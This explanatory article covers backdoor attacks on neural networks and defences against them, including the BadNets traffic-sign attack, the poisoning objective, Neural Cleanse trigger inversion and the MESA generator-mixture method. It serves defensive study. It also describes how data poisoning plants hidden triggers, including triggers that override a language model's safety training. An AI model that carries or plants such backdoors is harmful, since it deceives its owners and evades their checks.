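# Defending against backdoors whose trigger distribution is unknown: groups of submodels and the limits of fixed-shape assumptions

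## Backdoors, triggers and the search for them

A backdoor, which many researchers call a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model during training. It appears only when an input carries a trigger, which is a pattern or a change to the input that activates the behaviour. On ordinary inputs the model works as its owner expects.

The usual example is a traffic sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks to find road signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added copies of stop signs to the training pictures, with a small image about the size of a Post-it note pasted near the bottom, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. They did this three times, with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, and the networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the altered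 stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Accuracy on pictures without a sticker hardly revealed the backdoors. A clean network averaged 90.0% over the three kinds of sign, and the backdoored networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. The gap was larger on speed-limit signs alone, where the clean network scored 88.3% and the one with the bomb trigger 76.3%, but a buyer has no clean copy to compare against.

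Backdoors have since spread beyond road signs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes triggers that override a language model's safety training or make it write vulnerable code. The report concludes a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2019.

### The attack as a training objective

*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) describes an attack by its trigger, application rule, target class and poison rate. The trigger $x$ is here the picture of the yellow square. The application rule $Apply(m, x)$ puts the trigger into an input $m$; for image triggers, it typically overwrites some pixels of $m$ with those of $x$, at a fixed or random place. The target class $c$ is the answer the attacker wants, here "speed limit". The poison rate $r$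 is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. The trigger the attacker used in training is called the original trigger, to distinguish it from a different one that a defender may well find.

In words, the attacker trains the model to give the correct label on most examples, and to give the target class on the few that carry the trigger. As a formula, for a model $P$ and a training set $\mathcal{D}$ of images $m$ with correct labels $y$, an attacker who poisons each image with probability $r$ minimises, on average,

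$$
\sum_{(m,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[(1-r)\,\mathcal{L}\big(P(m),\, y\big) \;+\; r\,\mathcal{L}\big(P(Apply(m,x)),\, c\big)\Big]
$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the label in question. The term weighted by $1-r$ is ordinary training. Because it carries nearly all the weight, the model still learns its proper job, and the term weighted by $r$ adds a second, narrow one. Gu and colleagues could see the two jobs side by side in one of their traffic-sign networks: three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture, and the other neurons hardly reacted to it.

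This version of the loss suits an attacker who runs the training. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write it as two sums, one over the benign examples and one over the poisoned ones. Their version suits a weaker attacker who can only add examples to the dataset. The owner then trains with the usual loss and plants the backdoor without knowing it. In clean-label attacks, the attacker cannot even change labels, so the poisoned examples keep their correct ones.

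In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that researchers most often test poison rates of 1% and 5%. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks at a much lower rate, 0.005%.

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, compute the ASR over the whole test set, while Guo and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. Leaving them out is safer, because with ten equally common classes, a trigger with no effect would otherwise have an ASR of about 10%.

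Evaluating a defence also requires both the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, because a defence can bring the ASR to zero by ruining the model. Abad and colleagues found that roughly 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report the ASR, but only about 48% and 39% report clean accuracy. When they ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, a large and varied image collection, several left the model with clean accuracy close to zero.

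### What the defender knows

In most of this literature, the defender starts after training has finished. Reese and colleagues say their programme starts there because organisations take models from vendors and open repositories and seldom see the training data or process. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed also work on finished models. The reviewers regard this as a worst case, because the attack has already succeeded, and would like more work on the earlier stages.

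Papers differ slightly in what they assume the defender has. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) assumes access to the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean inputs and enough computing power to test and modify the model. Qiao and colleagues assume the same and also that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size, which is a strong assumption when the attack is unknown. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a method for checking adapted versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which may come from outside the model's own task.

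None of these defenders has the poisoned training data or the trigger, or knows in advance whether the model has a backdoor. Measuring accuracy on clean inputs does not reveal one, because the attacker trained the model to be accurate on them. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, since even a patch of three by three colour pixels can take about $10^{65}$ forms.

Discarding a suspicious model is not always practical. Wang and colleagues point out that the owner may have no other supplier for an uncommon task, and that someone who has only the model and some validation data cannot train a replacement.

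### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

"Defending against backdoors" can mean any of four things, and a method that does one well may be no use for the others.

- Detecting a backdoored model: the defender examines the model, usually before putting it to work, and decides whether to trust it.
- Detecting a triggered input: the model is already in use, and the defender wants to stop individual inputs that carry a trigger.
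- Recovering a trigger: the defender searches the model for an input pattern that produces the suspected behaviour. This is trigger inversion.
- Removing the backdoor: the defender changes the model so that triggers stop working, and tries to keep its clean accuracy.

STRIP, a well-known method for the second task, perturbs each incoming input and checks whether the prediction changes. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) explains that a trigger tends to dominate the rest of the image, so the prediction stays suspiciously steady. SentiNet, another such method, looks for the image region that most influences the prediction and checks whether that region has the same effect in other images, according to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025). Neither method provides a way to repair the model.

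Reese and colleagues note that a detector can always miss a backdoor, and that removal always lowers clean accuracy somewhat, even when the model had no backdoor to remove. Removal also isn't guaranteed to eliminate every hidden behaviour, and they still consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

Backdoors are also hard to detect because models that nobody has tampered with have weak spots too. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool such a model, and some adversarial patches work on many images, much as a trigger does. Models also learn accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as a link between cows and grass. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans, and false alarms were a major issue throughout the TrojAI programme. A pattern that reliably flips a model's answer is therefore evidence of a backdoor, but it doesn't prove that someone planted one.

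Trigger inversion is especially important because a recovered trigger helps with the other three tasks. An unusually small trigger suggests that the model has a backdoor. The neurons that a recovered trigger activates can be used to filter incoming inputs, and the trigger itself can be used to repair the model. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, especially once the models grew larger, though it takes a lot of computing.

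### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse was the first widely used method of trigger inversion, and *Quantization Blindspots* still treats it as the foundation of the approach. Its idea is geometrical. In a clean model, turning every input into, say, a speed-limit sign takes a large change to the picture, because the inputs start out far from that class. A backdoor is a shortcut. However far away an input starts, adding the trigger is enough, so the change need be no larger than the trigger itself. If $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ stands for the smallest change that sends all inputs to class $i$, and $|x|$ for the size of the trigger, Wang and colleagues expect

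$$
\delta_{\forall\to c} \;\le\; |x| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq c}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}.
$$

The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of a trigger, provided that the trigger works on every input. The right-hand inequality rests on the assumption that the attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice.

The method starts by picking one class and treating it as the target. It then looks for a trigger in two parts: a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the colours, and a mask $w$, which determines where and how strongly those colours replace the original picture. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and for each colour channel $k$, the altered image is

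$$
m'_{i,j,k} = (1-w_{i,j})\, m_{i,j,k} + w_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,k}.
$$

A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern, and a value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged. Real attackers had mostly used masks of zeros and ones. Wang and colleagues also allow values in between, so that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can adjust the mask gradually.

Writing $A(m, w, \Delta)$ for the altered image and $S$ for the set of clean images, the search solves

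$$
\min_{w,\Delta}\;\; \mathcal{L}\big(P(A(m,w,\Delta)),\, c\big) + \lambda\,|w| \qquad \text{for } m \in S.
$$

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class $c$. The second is the $L_1$ norm of the mask, which is the sum of its entries. For a mask of zeros and ones, this is the number of pixels the trigger covers. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images, once altered, end up in class $c$. The search changes only the mask and the pattern, not the model's weights.

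Next the method repeats the search for every other class, since the defender does not know which one the attacker chose. A model with $N$ classes yields $N$ candidate triggers. Even a class the attacker did not target yields one, because a large enough patch will make the model assign any image to any class. This repetition accounts for most of the computation. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the full search took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and dropping unpromising classes early reduced this to 1.3 hours. K-Arm, a later method from the TrojAI programme, concentrates the search on the most promising classes and cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner.

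The defender now compares the sizes of the masks and looks for one that is abnormally small. The method uses medians because an outlier would pull down the mean. Suppose five classes give masks of size 80, 90, 100, 110 and 12. The median is 90, and the distances from it are 10, 0, 10, 20 and 78. The median of those distances is 10, which is multiplied by a standard constant of 1.4826 to give about 14.8. Dividing each distance by 14.8 gives the anomaly index. The last class scores about 5.3, and no other class scores above 1.4. Neural Cleanse flags any class with an index above 2 whose mask is smaller than the median.

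Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. One of the six classified German traffic signs into 43 classes. Its original trigger, a white square of four by four pixels in the bottom right corner, worked on 97.4% of test images. The recovered trigger appeared in the same corner, with a mask of size 14.71 compared with the original's 16. The method also produced some false positives. In the large face-recognition model, it flagged 23 classes that were not the backdoor's target along with the one that was.

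In the last step, unlearning, the defender fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled images that carry the recovered trigger. In the traffic-sign model, this cut the ASR of the original trigger from 97.4% to 0.14% but also lowered clean accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%.

These results come from small image models with small square or watermark-like triggers, and later attackers found ways around the assumption that the trigger is a compact patch. The general method has lasted better than its details. *CLIP-Inspector* still optimises a trigger for each candidate class, gives each class an anomaly score and looks for the outlier, but it limits how much each pixel can change instead of how many pixels the trigger covers.

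The search also returns only one mask and one pattern for each class, however many other triggers would work. Wang and colleagues inserted nine white-square triggers into the traffic-sign model, one in each corner, one on each edge and one in the centre. All nine led to the same target class with an ASR above 90%. A single round of detection and patching found and disabled only one of them, and it took three rounds to bring the ASR of all nine below 5%.

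## The many triggers that one backdoored model accepts

The attacker planted all nine white squares in the traffic-sign model, but a model can also respond to triggers that nobody planted. When an attacker trains a model with a single pattern, many other patterns can often control it too, some of them quite unlike the original. These other patterns are called alternative triggers. Qiao and colleagues call the whole collection, including the original, the valid trigger distribution.

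Their definition starts from the space of all candidates. A patch of three by three pixels has three colour values for each pixel, so 27 numbers describe it completely, and every possible patch is a point in a 27-dimensional space. Let $F(x)$ be the ASR of the patch $x$ on a particular model. The valid trigger distribution is a probability density $f$ that is higher wherever the ASR is higher:

$$
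F(x) = g\big(f(x)\big), \qquad g \text{ strictly increasing.}
$$

Qiao and colleagues leave the exact choice of $g$ open. The simplest choice makes the density proportional to the ASR,

$$
f(x) = \frac{F(x)}{\int F(u)\,du},
$$

so that a patch that works on 90% of images has twice the density of one that works on 45%.

The "distribution" $f$ describes which patterns work and how well, but nobody draws triggers from it. In practice, the definition needs a cut-off, because any model misclassifies a few images as the target class. Qiao and colleagues include every trigger that controls the output "with a positive probability", which, read literally, would include almost every patch. When they plotted the set for several triggers, they used a threshold of 0.9 to show only highly effective ones.

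### Three meanings of "trigger distribution"

The phrase "trigger distribution" can refer to the attacker's choices, to the behaviour of the trained model or to the defender's expectations.

The attacker's distribution describes which triggers the attacker uses and how often. In the simplest attack, it contains a single pattern, though some randomness may remain. For example, Qiao and colleagues put their pattern at a random place in each poisoned image. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) treat the triggers in the training data and the triggers at the time of use as separate distributions, since an attacker can use different triggers at each stage. Only the attacker knows what these distributions are.

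Even the attacker does not know a backdoored model's valid trigger distribution. The attacker chooses a pattern and a poison rate, but training determines which other patterns the model will respond to. Anyone with access to the model can measure the attack success rate (ASR) of a given pattern, but there are far too many possible patches to test them all. The usual methods for learning a distribution of images can't be used either, because they need a collection of samples from the distribution, and no one has one without first finding patterns that work.

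The defender's prior is what the defender expects an attack to look like before examining the model. Defenders seldom write it as a probability distribution and more often express it by restricting the search. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a small mask, and Qiao and colleagues look only among patches of about the right size. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that every defence relies on some such assumption, stated or not. Some defences assume that poisoned examples are separated from clean ones in the network's internal representations. Others assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Defenders can identify their prior because they chose it, but they can't know whether the attack fits it.

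The prior also limits what a defender can learn about the model. A search among three-by-three patches can only return such patches, so it will not reveal whether the same model also responds to a colour tint over the whole picture. Any recovered trigger distribution therefore depends on the candidate set and application rule the defender chose.

### What repeated inversion found

Qiao and colleagues got the idea from running trigger inversion several times on the same backdoored model. Puzzlingly, the recovered triggers varied a great deal, and so did the success of repairs that used them.

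To find out why, they attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with one three-by-three trigger. They then repeated the inversion from different random starts. The recovered triggers formed a continuous set in the space of possible patches, and many had a higher ASR than the original trigger.

A pattern found by inversion can work better than the attacker's own trigger. The attacker fixed the original trigger before the backdoor existed, and training only had to make that trigger work, not make it the most effective one. Inversion adjusts its pattern to suit the finished model.

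Qiao and colleagues then plotted the set, using triggers from the generators they had trained to cover it (described in the next section). For one original trigger, they compared thresholds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The range of patterns clearly grew as the threshold fell, so a defender who cares about moderately effective triggers has more to cover. The plots for different original triggers also looked very different, with some showing a single mass of patterns and others showing separate clusters.

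Their clearest example of a split is a checkerboard trigger of alternating black and white pixels. The model responded to both the checkerboard and its inverse, with black and white swapped, even though the two differ at every pixel and so are as far apart as two black-and-white patches can be. This may be because both patterns contain the same two-by-two checkerboard blocks in different positions. Since the attack placed the trigger at random locations, a network that had learned to detect these blocks would react to both patterns.

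A single recovered trigger cannot represent a set like this. Gradient descent starts from a random patch and stops at one pattern, which will resemble either the checkerboard or its inverse. Averaging the results of two runs doesn't help, because the average of a checkerboard and its inverse is a plain grey square. If the defender fine-tunes the model to ignore the recovered pattern, triggers in the other cluster may still work, and the original trigger may be among them. In the cases they plotted, Qiao and colleagues saw little similarity between the original trigger and the single recovered one. They suggest this is why repairs based on one trigger sometimes fail badly.

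The plots use t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two by keeping close neighbours together and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Some transitional patterns also appeared between the checkerboard and its inverse. These may partly come from the generator, which is a continuous function of its random input and so cannot move from one cluster to another without producing something in between. Neither point affects the main observation that two opposite patterns both worked.

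### How much a trigger can change

The experiments so far use small patches on small images, but other work has reached similar conclusions. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) rejects the common assumption that only someone who has the trigger can exploit a poisoned classifier.

An experiment in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) at first seems to show the opposite. They also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with a three-by-three patch, this time made of black and grey pixels and always placed in the bottom right corner during training. When they moved the patch by two or three pixels at test time, its ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. Changing the patch's appearance could also disable it. The ASR dropped sharply as they darkened the grey pixels from their original value of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

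This fragility allows a defence that takes little computation, which is to transform every picture before the model classifies it. Mirroring the pictures cut the ASR of the corner patch from 100% to about 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Against one clean-label attack, however, mirroring left the ASR at about 96%.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Li and colleagues moved the patch, which changes the application rule, while Qiao and colleagues kept the rule fixed and varied the pattern. Qiao and colleagues' model was also trained with the trigger in many places, whereas Li and colleagues' model was trained with it in only one. How widely a backdoor generalises seems to depend partly on how much the trigger varied in training. The set of working patterns can also be narrow in one direction and wide in another. Making the grey pixels brighter than 128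 did not reduce the ASR at all, so even this fragile trigger had a range of brighter alternatives.

In text, the candidate triggers are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies backdoors in LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt a text-to-image model to a new subject or style. A backdoored LoRA produces the attacker's chosen content when the trigger appears in the prompt. The scanner ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the LoRA responds to it. A token from the original trigger ranked first for 89.4% of 840 backdoored LoRAs and in the top five for 99.4%.

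Some of the other tokens near the top were fragments of a longer trigger. Others were neighbours, which are tokens that the text encoder represents similarly, often because they are close in meaning or spelling. If the trigger is "fashion", for instance, the score of "fashionable" may also rise. Liu and Zhang found that most of the fragments and neighbours could activate the backdoor, and concluded that training had affected a local region of the vocabulary, not just the exact trigger.

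The size of that region varied, which caused problems for the detector. To decide whether a LoRA has a backdoor, the detector divides the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the twenty highest. If a handful of tokens stand out, the result is close to 1. If all twenty are equally high, it is 0.25, the same as if no token stood out. One trigger, the string "pass=9071", raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, and detection got worse. Comparing the top 1,000 tokens with the top 4,000 restored the detection rate to 100%. The choice of five assumed that a backdoor raises the scores of only a few tokens, which was wrong for this trigger. However, a raised score does not prove that a token activates the backdoor, so the number of working triggers may be well below 900.

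Feng and colleagues found more generally that a backdoor learned from one trigger can respond to a family of triggers that never appeared in training. These extra triggers may not be inevitable, though. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) found in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that backdoors built by hand, without poisoned training, can largely avoid them.

### Triggers and ordinary adversarial perturbations

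Any pattern that works counts as a valid trigger under the definition, regardless of why it works. Clean models also have weak spots, so some of the patterns a search returns may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

This is a minor concern for very small patches. When Qiao and colleagues searched for three-by-three triggers for the nine classes the attacker had not targeted, the average ASR stayed below 5.8%, compared with more than 94.3% for the true target. Nine pixels were evidently too few to fool the model without the help of a backdoor, so almost everything the search found for the target class must have depended on the backdoor.

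Larger patches can act as triggers even in a clean model. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. In one round of the TrojAI competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. The planted triggers in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to allow for large ones. With the limit on trigger size set at 3,200 pixels, a scanner called ABS could flag more than 400 of the clean models.

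Size alone does not distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a natural trigger that changes only about 22 by 22 pixels, a fifth as many as its planted counterpart. *Universal Soldier* (2023) warns that, with larger datasets, a class may have features strong enough to yield perturbations about as small as a backdoor trigger.

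Khaddaj and colleagues go further and conclude that, without further assumptions, the distinction between backdoor triggers and ordinary features is largely artificial. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. Nobody poisoned the data in either case, yet by most definitions the tennis ball is a backdoor trigger. Conversely, an attacker can plant a trigger that looks like an ordinary feature, such as a hat.

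One such assumption is that a trigger works because of the poisoning, so it should fail on a clean model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original triggers had an attack success rate close to chance on clean models, about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. This test is weaker for a pattern recovered by inversion, because the search fitted the pattern to one model and it might fail on another even if no backdoor was involved. Running the same search on clean models to see whether it succeeds as easily is a fairer test, but a defender often has no comparable clean models.

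Another approach is to examine what the pattern does inside the network. Abad and colleagues first showed why the ASR is not enough. They altered each picture separately to push it towards the target class, changing no colour value by more than 8/255 and using no information about the backdoor. A CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor put 98% of the altered pictures in the target class. Clean models without special protection are usually vulnerable to such attacks too, so this result alone is little evidence about the backdoor.

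They therefore ask whether a pattern shifts the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger. If $\mu^{\text{clean}}$ is the average feature vector of clean images at some layer, and $\mu^{\text{trig}}$ the average for the same images with the original trigger, the backdoor direction is

$$
d = \frac{\mu^{\text{trig}} - \mu^{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu^{\text{trig}} - \mu^{\text{clean}} \rVert}.
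$$

To check that this direction affects the model's prediction, Abad and colleagues took the features of 100 clean images and moved them along $d$. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at six tenths of the distance to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. They then searched for patterns that make the model predict the target class and also move the features along $d$. They counted these as alternative triggers, and some of them still work after a repair.

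This is a better criterion than the ASR, but computing $d$ requires the original trigger, which a defender normally lacks. The direction is also not specific to the backdoor, because moving along $d$ mainly raises the model's score for the target class. Any perturbation that reaches that class must raise the same score, so even an ordinary perturbation is likely to align with $d$ to some degree. The alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues found are also tailored to individual pictures, whereas a typical trigger works on many. They say the strongest evidence would be a single alternative pattern that worked across many inputs and models.

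The method of Liu and colleagues does not need the original trigger. Given a candidate trigger that turns one class into another, such as hummingbird into junco, it first uses clean images to find the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. Copying the activity of these neurons from junco pictures to hummingbird pictures should make the model answer "junco", and copying in the other direction should make it answer "hummingbird". The method then finds the neurons that separate plain hummingbird pictures from those that carry the candidate trigger. It classifies the trigger as natural if the two sets largely overlap, because the trigger is then made of features that already distinguish the birds, and as planted if the sets differ, because something other than those features must then change the answer.

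On models from three rounds of TrojAI, this removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms that ABS had raised, but it also missed up to 30% more backdoors. The criterion itself probably causes some of these misses, because a planted trigger that looks like the target class would use much the same neurons as a natural one.

How much the distinction between planted backdoors and natural triggers matters depends on what the defender plans to do. Liu and colleagues advise against using a model with a planted backdoor at all, but they consider natural triggers unavoidable and would let people use models that have them with caution. They also found planted backdoors easier to repair. A junco's beak is good evidence of a junco, so training the model to ignore every pattern that works as a trigger may also make it ignore features it needs.

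## How a group of submodels approximates an unknown distribution

A single recovered trigger cannot represent a set with several clusters, so Qiao and colleagues use generators to draw many different triggers from the set. A generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into triggers. Their method, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), trains several small generators and mixes their outputs. Each generator is a submodel that covers the triggers above a certain level of effectiveness. On the small patches they tested, repairs based on these triggers were much more reliable than those based on one recovered trigger.

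### Learning from scores instead of samples

The usual ways of training an image generator need a collection of examples, and nobody has a collection of working triggers. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a second network to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to make images that the second network classifies as real. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each training image into a short code and rebuild the image from that code.

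The defender can only score candidate patches by running the model on them. This works for any patch, but it doesn't help the defender choose which patches to try.

Kumar, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*, explain why it is hard to turn a score into a source of examples. The traditional approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one candidate, repeatedly makes small random changes, and mostly keeps those that do not worsen the score. The chain can explore one cluster well, but it is exponentially unlikely to reach the next if a wide region of useless patterns separates them. Qiao and colleagues consider this approach impractical for triggers.

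Chemists and physicists have a similar problem when they can compute the energy of any arrangement of a molecule but have no sample of the arrangements it actually takes. Havens, Karrer and Shaul (2026), in *Flow Sampling*, write the unknown density as

$$
q(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{Z},
$$

where a program can compute $r(x)$ and its gradient at any point, but nobody has samples from $q$. The constant $Z$, which makes the total probability equal to one, is usually out of reach too. Their method trains a diffusion model on its own outputs and uses the gradient of $r$ to correct it. Nothing in the formula is specific to molecules. If $r$ were the logarithm of the attack success rate (ASR), $q$ would be a trigger distribution in which density is proportional to the ASR.

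Newer samplers of this kind still have trouble covering every cluster. According to *FUND* (2026), normalizing flows, which are generators that can learn from samples or scores, tend to cover only a few high-scoring regions when they learn from scores alone. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) describes how this happens in diffusion samplers, where the loss reinforces the clusters found early in training even if there are only a few. MESA, an earlier method, tries to prevent this collapse by rewarding variety directly.

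Text triggers add another difficulty because a generator cannot change a word gradually. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) therefore uses a language model to propose triggers and trains it against the suspected model by reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each proposed trigger.

### From thresholds to a mixture

MESA uses the three functions from the definition of the valid trigger distribution. The ASR $F(x)$ is the score, $f(x)$ is the density the defender wants to reproduce, and the strictly increasing function $g$ links them through $F(x) = g(f(x))$. For the algorithm, Qiao and colleagues also assume that $f$ is bounded above and that the slope of $g$ is at least some positive number $\omega$.

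The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose thresholds $\beta_1 < \beta_2 < \dots < \beta_N$ for the score. The theoretical version spaces them evenly, with $\beta_i = i/N$.
2. For each threshold, define the set of triggers that score above it, $\bar{\mathcal{X}}_i = \{x : F(x) > \beta_i\}$.
3. For each set that is not empty, train a generator $G_i$ to spread its outputs as widely as possible inside the set.
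4. Give each generator a weight $\gamma_i$. To draw a trigger, pick a generator at random according to the weights and feed it fresh random numbers.

The sets are nested because a trigger that scores above 0.8 also scores above 0.5. The strongest triggers belong to every set and the weakest to only one or two, so the mixture favours strong triggers even though no single generator does.

The third step measures spread by differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. For a generator whose outputs $X$ have density $p$, it is

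$$
h(X) = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx.
$$

Entropy is higher when outputs are more spread out. Within a set of volume $V$, the highest possible entropy is $\log V$, and only the uniform distribution reaches it. An ideal generator would therefore produce every trigger in its set equally often, with density $1/V$.

The weights in the fourth step are

$$
\gamma_i \;\propto\; \frac{e^{h(G_i(Z))}}{g'\big(g^{-1}(\beta_i)\big)},
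$$

where $Z$ is the random input and $g'$ is the derivative of $g$. The numerator is the volume of the set, because $e^{\log V} = V$. The denominator adjusts for the shape of $g$, and it is the same for every threshold if $g$ is a straight line.

The generator with the largest set, which includes the weakest triggers, gets the most weight because a uniform generator spreads its probability more thinly over a larger set. Its density is $1/V$, where $V$ is the size of the set, so multiplying by a weight of $V$ gives 1 for every generator. Each generator therefore adds a layer of the same thickness, and the layers stack into a staircase.

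### Why the mixture converges to the density

The proof follows the same picture. Suppose for now that the weights are exactly the volumes. Each generator then contributes 1 at every trigger in its set and 0 elsewhere. Adding up the contributions at a trigger $x$ counts how many thresholds $F(x)$ exceeds. Dividing the count by $N$ gives the score, rounded down to one of the thresholds:

$$
\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i\, p_i(x) - F(x)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N},
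$$

where $p_i$ is the density of the $i$-th generator. With ten thresholds, for instance, a patch with an ASR of 47% exceeds the thresholds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the staircase has a height of 0.4 there. With a thousand thresholds it would have a height of 0.469. As $N$ grows, the error shrinks to zero.

This reproduces $F$, and one more step is needed to get $f$. Instead of making all layers equally thick, MESA gives the layer at $\beta_i$ a thickness proportional to the slope of $g^{-1}$ at that point. The layers below $F(x)$ then add up to an approximation of the integral

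$$
\int_0^{F(x)} \big(g^{-1}\big)'(t)\,dt \;=\; g^{-1}\big(F(x)\big) \;=\; f(x),
$$

provided that $g(0) = 0$. The minimum slope $\omega$ ensures that no layer becomes infinitely thick. A final division makes the weights sum to one.

The theorem therefore shows how a defender can combine perfect generators. It assumes that each generator has reached the maximum entropy in its set, but does not guarantee that training will achieve this. A continuous generator also cannot entirely avoid producing transitional patterns between clusters, but these can be made arbitrarily rare, so the generator can come arbitrarily close to the ideal.

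A single generator could also learn a graded distribution. Kumar and colleagues train one to maximise its entropy plus the average of a log-density. If that log-density is $\log F$, the best possible generator would produce triggers with density exactly proportional to $F$. Qiao and colleagues prefer a group because each submodel has only part of the distribution to learn. A group also lets the defender choose $g$ after training the generators, because changing $g$ changes the weights but not the sets.

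### A worked example

Suppose a trigger is a single number and the possible triggers fill a line of length 8. The ASR is 0.3 on a stretch of length 5, 0.6 on a stretch of length 2 and 0.9 on a stretch of length 1. If density is proportional to the ASR, the density at $x$ is the ASR $F(x)$ divided by its total over the line, $5 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.9 = 3.6$. The three stretches should therefore have densities of $1/12$, $2/12$ and $3/12$.

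The defender does not know this and runs MESA with thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All triggers score above 0.25, so the first set has length 8. The set of triggers above 0.5 has length 3, and the set above 0.75 has length 1. An ideal generator for each set is uniform over it, with densities of $1/8$, $1/3$ and $1$ respectively.

Because $g$ is linear, the weights are proportional to the lengths 8, 3 and 1, which add up to 12. They are therefore $2/3$, $1/4$ and $1/12$. On the weakest stretch, only the first generator contributes, and the density of the mixture is

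$$
\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{12}.
$$

On the middle stretch, the second generator adds $\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{12}$, for a total of $2/12$. On the strongest stretch, the third adds $\frac{1}{12}\cdot 1$, for a total of $3/12$. These are the right densities, in the same 1:2:3 ratio as the ASR.

If the defender instead weights the three generators equally, the strongest triggers get a density of $\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{3}+1\right) \approx 0.486$. These triggers occupy an interval of length 1, so they make up about 49% of all triggers drawn, compared with 25% in the correct mixture.

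| ASR of the triggers | Length | Correct density | Share with correct weights | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 1/12 | 41.7% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2/12 | 33.3% | 30.6% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3/12 | 25.0% | 48.6% |

The match is exact only because the numbers are convenient. If the weakest triggers had an ASR of 0.45 instead of 0.3, they would still exceed just one threshold, and the mixture would not change. Detecting the difference would require more thresholds.

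### The version that runs on a real model

The theoretical algorithm needs a score with a gradient, a way to keep outputs inside a set that nobody can list, and a measurement of entropy. Qiao and colleagues replace each with an approximation.

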